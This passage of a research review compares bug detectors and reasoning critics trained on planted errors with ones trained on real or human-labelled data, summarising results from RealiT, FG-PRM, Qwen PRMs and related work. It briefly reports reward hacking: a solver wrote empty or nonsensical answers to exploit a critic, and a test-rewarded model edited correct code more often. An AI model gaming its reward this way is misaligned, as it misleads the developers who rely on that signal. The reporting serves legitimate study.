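The changes to the loss mattered much less than the two phases. Without the focal loss, the detector gave 43 correct and 24 false warnings, practically the same as with it. Without the contrastive term, it gave 48 correct and 32 false warnings.

### Operators and swapped arguments

He and colleagues repeated the comparison for two other kinds of bug.

| Training | Wrong operator: precision | Recall | Swapped arguments: precision | Recall |
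|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded bugs only | 9.7% | 49.1% | 1.3% | 39.8% |
| Real bugs only | 47.7% | 25.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed | 13.0% | 41.6% | 2.0% | 32.9% |
| Two seeded phases | 26.9% | 5.9% | 44.2% | 7.7% |
| Seeded, then real | 52.3% | 44.0% | 73.7% | 5.7% |

For wrong operators, 872 real bugs were enough to train a useful detector without any seeded ones. Training on seeded bugs first still raised recall from 25.9% to 44.0%. Real bugs alone probably worked better here than for variable misuse partly because many of these "bugs" follow a few fixed patterns. For example, the automatic search counted changes from `x == None` to `x is None`, the form Python's conventions call for, as fixes of real bugs. A detector can learn such a pattern from a few hundred examples, whereas the right variable depends on the function.

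For swapped arguments, the full method found only 14 of 246 bugs, with 5 false warnings. Its average precision was not clearly better than that of seeded training, so the second phase seems mainly to have made this detector give fewer warnings.

He and colleagues then ran the detectors on the latest versions of other projects and read 100 randomly chosen warnings for each kind of bug.

| Warnings | Bugs | Code quality problems | False |
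|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, without the style patterns | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

One of the variable misuses was in the image library imgaug, where a condition tests `x_px` twice and never checks whether `y_px` is too large. Half of the variable misuse warnings were bugs, a far higher share than the 19 in 1,000 that BugLab's developers found for their detector, although the projects and kinds of bug differ. The operator detector mostly flagged style issues. The swapped-argument detector did much worse than its 73.7% on the test set, mainly because it misjudged calls to functions that exist only in one project.

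### BugLab's bugs with and without real ones

He et al. also trained BugLab's graph network on random bugs and on bugs from BugLab's learned selector, with and without a second training phase on real bugs.

| Training | Variable misuse: precision | Recall | Wrong operator: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bugs | 1.3% | 36.3% | 5.6% | 42.6% |
| BugLab's bugs | 1.2% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 55.6% |
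| Random, then real | 57.1% | 1.2% | 44.6% | 11.8% |
| BugLab's, then real | 66.7% | 0.6% | 51.8% | 32.2% |

Training on BugLab's bugs raised recall, but for variable misuse the network also flagged about 24% of clean functions. It located the faulty variable in 15.5% of the buggy functions, no better than the 15.8% after training on random bugs. Much of the extra recall therefore came from flagging more functions, whether or not they were buggy.

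For wrong operators, however, starting from BugLab's bugs prepared the network much better for real ones. After the second phase, it found 158 real bugs, compared with 58 when it had started from random bugs, and its precision was also higher. The last two results for variable misuse come from only seven and three warnings, so they give almost no evidence of which starting point is better. He et al. also left out BugLab's code augmentation, so they didn't test the complete system.

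### RealiT and 33,000 real fixes

*Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2022) presents RealiT, which also trains on seeded bugs first and real bugs second, but keeps buggy and clean functions equally common in both phases. It covers variable misuse and wrong operators, negations and literals. The first phase uses up to 100 mutants of each of about 360,000 Python functions, while earlier detectors used one to five per function. The second phase uses 33,000 real bug fixes.

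The test had 2,028 real bugs from PyPIBugs, along with clean functions and new seeded bugs.

| Detector and training | Real bugs located | Seeded bugs located | Clean functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Transformer, up to 5 mutants per function | 23.0% | 81.3% | 25.6% |
| RealiT, seeded bugs only | 30.9% | 84.5% | 33.4% |
| RealiT, real bugs only | 16.1% | 8.6% | 19.3% |
| RealiT, up to 5 mutants, then real bugs | 38.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% |
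| RealiT, full training | 44.2% | 76.0% | 29.5% |

The best earlier design located 23.8% of the real bugs, and RealiT located nearly twice as many. Training on real fixes accounts for about two-thirds of that gain, since RealiT located 30.9% without them. The rest came from using more mutants, a small change to the network and a better search for the most likely combination of location and repair. As with DeepMutants, the detector that was better on real bugs was worse on seeded ones.

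Richter and Wehrheim tested whether the real bugs helped only because they occur in the kind of code where programmers make mistakes. They repaired each real bug, planted a random one in the same function and used the results for the second phase. RealiT then located only 32.6% of the real bugs, so the mistakes themselves mattered much more than the surrounding code.

The results for each kind of bug agree with those of He and colleagues. Trained on real fixes alone, RealiT located and repaired 7.4% of variable misuses, compared with 28.7% when trained on mutants alone. For wrong comparison operators, real fixes alone did slightly better than mutants alone, at 23.4% against 19.7%. Training on both gave the best results, 39.9% for variable misuses and 37.0% for wrong comparison operators.

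Training on about 1,000 real bug fixes was enough to noticeably improve the detector, and adding more improved it further. Mutants (code with seeded bugs) can replace some of the real fixes. Increasing the number of mutants per function from 5 to 100 helped at least as much as adding 3,300 real fixes, but going beyond 100 made the detector worse.

Despite its higher recall, RealiT would be nearly unusable on ordinary code without a stricter threshold. It flagged 29.5% of clean functions, so with 183 clean functions for each buggy one, fewer than 1% of its warnings would point to a real bug. Richter and Wehrheim attribute the contrast with He and colleagues' results mainly to RealiT's balanced training data, because a detector trained mostly on clean code may learn to report nothing. The balance explains RealiT's higher recall and probably its false alarms too.

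### What language models change

These detectors are small by current standards. CuBERT has 340 million parameters, and RealiT's network is smaller. Studies from 2025 and 2026 used much more capable models, but they mostly tested repair or prompted review, so they don't directly repeat the comparison between training on seeded bugs and training on real ones.

The best evidence that training on seeded bugs can still help with real ones comes from repair. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5,274 short programs, each with a synthetic bug in one line. After training, their 9-billion-parameter model resolved 32.7% of the real issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 25.9%, and a 27-billion-parameter model resolved 70.8%, up from 67.9%. The deliberate bugs in *BugPilot* brought no such gain, but the model trained on them had already been trained on thousands of successful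 repairs.

Much of the gain in *PreciseCoder* depended on the reward. When the 9-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for passing tests, it resolved 28.1% of the issues and became more likely to edit code that had no bug. Asked to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, it left 36.6% unchanged before training and 30.7% afterwards. Zhan and colleagues then added a reward based on the recorded repair, which gives credit only for edited lines that the planted bug required. After training with both rewards, the model left 51.6% unchanged, although it had never trained on a correct program.

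This is encouraging because a precise reward seems to provide some of the benefit of clean examples. But the model still changed nearly half of the correct programs. This rate isn't comparable with a false positive rate in code review, because the request to fix the programs implied that something was wrong with them.

Detectors of security flaws can do worse on a new dataset even when they were trained on real bugs. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) trained UniXcoder, a small code model, on BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities. The model scored 0.776 on held-out examples from BigVul and 0.519 on a separate, manually checked test set. Wrong labels and duplicates in older collections such as BigVul explain part of this drop, so poor results on new code don't by themselves show that training on seeded bugs is the cause.

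Li and colleagues then trained UniXcoder on a cleaner collection of real vulnerabilities, and it scored 0.767 on the same test set. Adding vulnerabilities written by language models raised the score to 0.874. However, the same generator had supplied test examples for kinds of vulnerability that were rare in the real data, so the detector may partly have learned the generator's style. People can't easily rule this out by inspecting the examples. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 Python programmers correctly told real bugs from model-made ones only 55% of the time, but a detector trained on thousands of examples could learn patterns that people wouldn't notice in a single one.

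Prompted models also detect artificial flaws more easily than real ones. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did well on a synthetic suite of vulnerabilities but struggled with real ones, and attributes the difference to the more varied and complex style of real code. The models that reviewed hardware designs in Mahmud's test also missed real bugs more often than planted ones, but false alarms were the bigger problem. On the main test, the twelve models together rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

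Even a very good reviewer raises mostly false alarms when bugs are rare enough. At its error rates in that test, Claude Haiku 5.5 would have a precision of about 86% if one module in ten were buggy, but only about 23% with 183 correct modules for each buggy one. That is nearly seven times the precision of He and colleagues' detector trained only on seeded bugs at the same ratio, but the estimate is rough because it depends on only two false alarms.

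Tests on realistic data confirm the problem. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) examined models that predict whether a code change introduces a vulnerability. On FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 89% to 98% when the data included realistic numbers of safe changes. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because this measure drops as bugs become rarer even if the detector stays the same. But two of the models that had done best on easier data also tended to call every change safe, like He and colleagues' detector trained only on real bugs. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) also reports that false alarms limit the practical use of detectors based on language models.

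Better results often come from a narrower search. *BugScope* (2025), a system using Claude 3.7, found 29 of 33 known bugs and 8 others with a precision of 86%. To save money, the search started only from files with a known bug, which removed most of the clean code that causes false alarms.

These false alarms already burden maintainers of open-source software. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as bugs below 5%. Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In that paper's trials, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a vulnerability, but a single practical test showed that the vulnerability didn't exist.

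## Reasoning critics trained on planted errors compared with human-labelled data

For code, two groups (He and colleagues, and Richter and Wehrheim) each trained the same detector on seeded bugs, on real bugs, and on both in sequence. No equally well-controlled experiment appears to exist for critics of written reasoning. Existing comparisons usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the planted errors contributed.

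### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose one critic learns from planted errors, another learns from errors that people marked, and the first scores higher. The planted errors deserve the credit only if the two critics were otherwise alike in five respects:

- The base model. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, prompted Qwen3-4B to judge the solutions in ProcessBench without training it as a critic, and it scored an F1 of 63.8. A critic trained on PRM800K's human labels, but built on the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores 56.5.
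- The number of examples. Equal numbers show whether a planted error teaches as much as a human-labelled one. Since planted errors are cheap, a developer may care more about what the same money buys, which is a different experiment.
- The problems and solutions. Training on competition problems helps a critic judge competition problems, whoever labels the steps.
- The detail of the labels. PRM800K marks steps as good, neutral or bad. The critic that scores 56.5 learned to classify steps as right or wrong, with neutral steps counted as right. Pisano and Navigli kept all three levels, trained the same base model to predict a number instead, and reached 60.6.
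- The test. Training on errors planted in formal logic helped Chi and Wang's critics choose among eight solutions to logic problems, but they describe the transfer to judging mathematics as only preliminary.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Pisano and Navigli point out that PRM800K's annotators only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time to qualify.

### FG-PRM against human step labels

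The most direct comparison comes from Li and colleagues, whose FG-PRM consists of six PRMs, one for each kind of planted error. To choose among solutions, it gives each one the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\sum_{t}\log r_t^{(k)},$$

where $r_t^{(k)}$ is the probability that step $t$ is free of errors of kind $k$. A step that all six models consider sound adds almost nothing to the sum, and a step that one of them rejects lowers it sharply.

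Li and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each test problem and had each critic pick one. The table shows the share of correct picks for critics built on LongFormer.

| Critic | Training solutions | Models | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | None | 0 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| PRM, human step labels | About 700 per benchmark | 1 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| PRM, rollout labels | 12,000 in total | 1 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
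| PRM, planted errors labelled only as right or wrong | 12,000 per benchmark | 1 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| PRM, planted errors labelled by kind | 12,000 per benchmark | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Whole-solution critics, one for each kind | 12,000 per benchmark | 6 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| FG-PRM | 12,000 per benchmark | 6 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

FG-PRM beat the critic trained on human labels by five points on GSM8K and four on MATH. But FG-PRM had about 17 times as many training examples, more detailed labels and six models instead of one.

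The critic in the fourth row lacks two of these advantages. It is a single model trained on the same planted errors, labelled only as right or wrong, and it did practically as well as the critic trained on human labels. With Llama-3-8B as the base, the critic trained on planted errors scored 0.90 and 0.54, and the one trained on human labels scored 0.90 and 0.53. The planted errors therefore didn't beat human labels when the critics were otherwise similar, even though there were far more planted errors than human labels.

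This could mean that a planted error teaches much less than a human-labelled one. It could also mean that extra examples of any kind had stopped helping, especially as the 12,000 solutions were variations on a few hundred problems. Li and colleagues didn't train a critic on only 700 planted errors, so their results can't separate these explanations.

Labelling the type of error gave almost no benefit when a single model had to learn all six types. Li and colleagues attribute this to imbalance, because most steps contain no error and the model can do well by usually answering "no error". Six whole-solution critics scored no better than one PRM, so FG-PRM's advantage seems to need both step labels and separate models. However, the comparison lacks an obvious control, which is six ordinary PRMs trained on the same right-or-wrong labels with their scores combined. This control matters because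 combining several models often gives a steadier ranking, whatever data they learned from.

The test is also small, with 100 problems per benchmark, so FG-PRM's lead over the human-labelled PRM is five problems on one and four on the other. Li and colleagues averaged over three sets of samples, which reduces the effect of chance in the sampled solutions but not in the choice of problems. Their significance tests compare the critics with choosing the most common answer, not FG-PRM with the human-labelled PRM.

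Removing any one of the six Llama-based models lowered accuracy by one to four points on GSM8K and two to five on MATH. The six losses add up to 16 points on GSM8K and 19 on MATH, although the complete system led the PRM trained on human-labelled data by only three and five. The models may depend heavily on each other, and some of the losses could be noise.

### Natural errors that people marked

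Li and colleagues also tested whether FG-PRM could find natural errors. For each kind of error, they had ChatGPT solve 50 MATH problems, and five specialists in language processing marked the faulty steps. Every selected solution contained at least one error of the required kind.

On natural context inconsistencies, where a step contradicts the question, FG-PRM had an F1 of 0.526, compared with 0.394 for the PRM trained on human labels. On planted inconsistencies the scores were 0.488 and 0.399, so FG-PRM's lead was larger on natural errors than on the planted errors it had trained on. FG-PRM was the best of the tested models at finding natural logical inconsistencies, but it did slightly worse than ChatGPT and Claude on wrong facts and fabrications. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results to its smaller size and more limited knowledge.

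The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary PRM, which never learned to distinguish kinds of error. If it flags a miscalculation in a test for context inconsistencies, the test presumably counts the flag as wrong.

In one of the paper's own examples, FG-PRM misses a simple arithmetic error. The problem asks for the surface area of a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11. Step 6 calculates 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70, so its total is 338 instead of 334. FG-PRM gave this step a score of 0.87, which rates it as mostly correct. It then correctly rejected step 7, which uses the wrong edge lengths, with a score of 0.07. The single model trained on right-or-wrong labels accepted both steps. Li and colleagues present the example as a success because of step 7, but FG-PRM would have failed if the task had been to identify the first error.

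### Rollout and judge labels against PRM800K

In a much larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on human labels and on two automated alternatives, labels from rollouts and labels from a 72-billion-parameter model that judged each step. The table shows F1 on ProcessBench and average accuracy at choosing among eight solutions.

| Labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
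|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, the team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The critic trained on human labels was the best at locating errors, though it was trained on the fewest solutions. It also did well on harder problems, even though its training data, PRM800K, covers only MATH. Critics trained on rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and badly on competition problems. On OlympiadBench, the critic trained on the team's rollouts found 12.7% of the errors and accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions.

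The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they share the same solutions and differ only in their labels. Labelling with the judge instead of rollouts raised average F1 from 40.1 to 46.5 and the share of correct OlympiadBench solutions that the critic accepted from 41.3% to 97.1%. The human-labelled critic differs from both in its solutions and its labels.

Best-of-8 would have led to a different conclusion, since it ranked the team's rollout labels first and human labels third. But all four critics did worse than taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. FG-PRM's comparison with human labels relies on the same kind of test.

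Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the error's position, about 40% of the 860,000. A critic trained on these located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. On a larger set of three million solutions, hard and soft rollout labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained.

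Critics trained on better automated labels can therefore outperform those trained on a fixed set of human labels. The 7-billion-parameter critic that the team released from this work scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the critic trained on PRM800K from the same base model, but it learned from far more data and from the judgements of a much larger model. *SCAN* (2025) also reports a critic that outperformed one trained on PRM800K, by correcting noisy rollout labels. However, when Fan and colleagues applied that method to Qwen3-4B, the trained critic scored 61.7, slightly less than the 63.8 that the model had scored with prompting alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, still concludes that automatic step labels can be worse than those from people or model judges.

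None of this tests planted errors, because rollouts and judges label mistakes that models made on their own. The Qwen results show that accurate labels matter a lot, which favours planting errors, but they don't show how much training on unnatural errors would harm a critic.

### When planted errors cover the natural ones

An obvious remedy is to plant the same mistakes that models make. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

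They first trained models on correct solutions, studied the models' mistakes, and wrote an injector to imitate them. In one example, the correct step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The injector carries a digit wrongly and writes 106,252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct step. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four such errors. Training included the admission and the correction but not the wrong step, so that the model wouldn't learn to make the error.

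To see whether the injector's errors matched natural ones, Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions with multiplication errors from each model trained only on correct solutions. They ran the injector 10,000 times at the point of each error. It reproduced the exact natural error at least once in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model.

They then cut solutions off just after an error and asked the model trained on planted errors to continue them. The table shows how often the model recognised the error.

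| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Models that recognised an error often didn't fix it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the wrong step. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for Qwen and Llama but didn't help Gemma.

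The coverage figures apply only to multiplication, so the fall from 94% to 8% doesn't show that the model failed on Sudoku errors its injector had covered. Gemma's fall from 83% to 20% is better evidence of such a failure, since its coverage was 99.0%.

Coverage also counts errors that the injector rarely produces. An error with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being produced has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts, and so of counting as covered. Yet it might never appear in the training data, which included about 100,000 wrong steps spread over many problems. How often the injector produces an error may matter more. For Qwen, the injector gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in 70% of cases, compared with 30% for Gemma, and Qwen recognised far more of its natural errors. The connection is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it.

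### What this implies for separate critics

The experiment is closer to a test of critics than its title suggests. The version trained on planted errors had to recognise natural errors made by a different version, trained only on correct solutions. The two versions shared a base model, though, so they probably had many of the same blind spots. A critic built on a different or larger model might not share them.

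The task was also harder than a critic's in one respect, because the model had to interrupt its own solution without being asked, after training in which most steps were correct. A natural error might have made an admission more likely, but not likely enough for the model to write it. A PRM scores every step, and developers can lower the threshold for calling a step wrong. Wu and colleagues measured how often the model recognised errors but not how often it interrupted correct steps, so their results don't show how well it could distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

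Their results are good evidence that very small models can learn to recognise an injector's errors without learning to recognise their own. They also show that a list of realistic error types doesn't guarantee that training will carry over. They don't establish that separate critics fail in the same way, and FG-PRM's results on context inconsistencies suggest that some don't.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to plant more realistic errors. In early trials, the outputs often contained errors that looked implausible or statements that a mistake was being made, so the team kept its hand-written injector.

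### Errors planted by people and by models

People can plant errors as well as mark them, as CriticGPT's contractors did. No published experiment appears to have trained the same critic once on errors planted by people and once on errors planted by a model.

McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, and even ChatGPT with only a prompt, caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. The contractors made fewer comments and sometimes lacked the necessary specialist knowledge. The bugs they missed are a reason to prefer human-planted errors to human-marked ones, since people who plant a bug know where it is. The result doesn't show whether people plant more useful bugs than models do. To test that, developers could have a contractor and a model each plant one bug in the same answer, train a critic on each kind of bug in the same way, and compare the critics on natural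 bugs.

*Tricky²* starts from 3,043 faulty programs written by people and uses language models to add another bug while leaving the original one in place. A critic could therefore encounter a human error and a model-planted error in the same file. But the human errors occurred naturally rather than being planted, and the dataset is a benchmark that doesn't compare ways of training critics.

*OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a better-controlled experiment on critics that judge actions in graphical interfaces, such as clicks. Its developers paired 50,000 correct actions with either 50,000 synthetic wrong actions or 50,000 actions that a GPT model had labelled as wrong, and kept the training procedure and test the same. The critic trained on synthetic errors clearly did better than the one trained on GPT's labels, which did worse than the baseline. The developers attribute that to noise in the labels.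 The result supports planting errors over having a model label them, but the experiment didn't include human labels.

Stepanewk's planted bugs worked nearly as well as a human dataset of the same size, but they were used to train repair models rather than critics, and repair models can assume that a bug is present.

### Critics trained without step labels

In 2026, several teams developed alternatives to error injection that also don't need people to locate errors.

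*The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM using only whether each whole solution is right. The critic gives every step $t$ a probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by that point. Training combines these into one verdict for the solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The weights favour the most suspicious steps, and a smaller $\alpha$ favours them more strongly. If three steps have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the verdict is 0.54 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 with $\alpha = 0.2$. Using only the highest probability failed in the researchers' trials. The last step's probability already covers the whole solution, so the critic learned to judge that step and gave the earlier ones meaningless scores.

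A critic based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and trained with only final answers as labels scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. A critic with the same base trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 27.8, so those labels seem to have been worse than no step labels. Both scores are well below the 56.5 from training on human step labels.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested how much it helps to know where the error is. They trained Qwen3-4B on PRM800K with its step labels, and again after reducing these to one label per solution, which was "wrong" if people had marked any step wrong. The second critic almost matched the first with the best $\alpha$, but that $\alpha$ was chosen by its score on the test itself, which slightly inflates the result. Even so, the result suggests that most of what the critic gained from the human labels came from reliable verdicts on whole solutions. If the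 same holds for planted errors, knowing their exact position may help less than it seems.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* goes further and uses no correctness labels. An existing language model reads a solution with a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first error. If the error is in step $j$, the score is

$$\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

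where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for the two signs after step $t$. The critic then learns to choose positions with high scores. The model scores about 13 solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. This can reward choosing the same answer every time, such as "no error". The researchers therefore add a penalty when more than three-quarters of the choices in a batch are either "no error" or "the first step".

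The researchers trained one critic this way on PRM800K's solutions without the labels, and another from the same base model on the same solutions with the labels. The first scored 60.1% at choosing among eight solutions, and the second scored 60.0%. This is the fairest comparison with human labels in the section, but the test hardly separates critics, since eight other PRMs trained on very different data all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. On ProcessBench, the unsupervised critic averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the same base model judging each solution separately. The researchers acknowledge that it may locate errors less well than the best supervised critics.

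The unsupervised critic was more useful as a reward for training solvers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the human-labelled critic alone collapsed within 50 iterations, while training with the unsupervised critic finished normally. Another solver, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both critics, writing empty or nonsensical answers for the human-labelled one and a single sensible step for the unsupervised one. The researchers haven't established why the human-labelled critic was easier to exploit.

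Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, has the highest score. The critic writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and then decides whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on that final verdict, but it also encourages the critic to check the steps carefully, because doing so helps it reach the right verdict.

Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the critic's reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

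$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

$D$ is the true verdict and $R$ is what the model has worked out before it starts to reason. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict at that point. The second depends on $P_e$, the share of wrong verdicts, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which steps were correct. If these terms are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (for 10% wrong verdicts) and 0.2 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. The guarantee disappears if the critic can guess the verdict without reasoning, or if correct steps often lead to failure, as they can in agent tasks.

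With 3,200 solutions, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B's thinking version from 60.3 to 85.2. For the non-thinking version, training added 13.9 points with written reasoning and 0.7 without it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker starting model, kept getting better at judging whole solutions, but its ability to locate errors rose and then declined.

The newer critic's score of 85.2 is far above the PRM800K critic's 56.5, but their base models differ and only the newer critic reasons before it answers. Fan and colleagues didn't train Qwen3-4B on human step labels or planted errors, so their results don't show whether either kind of data would have worked as well.
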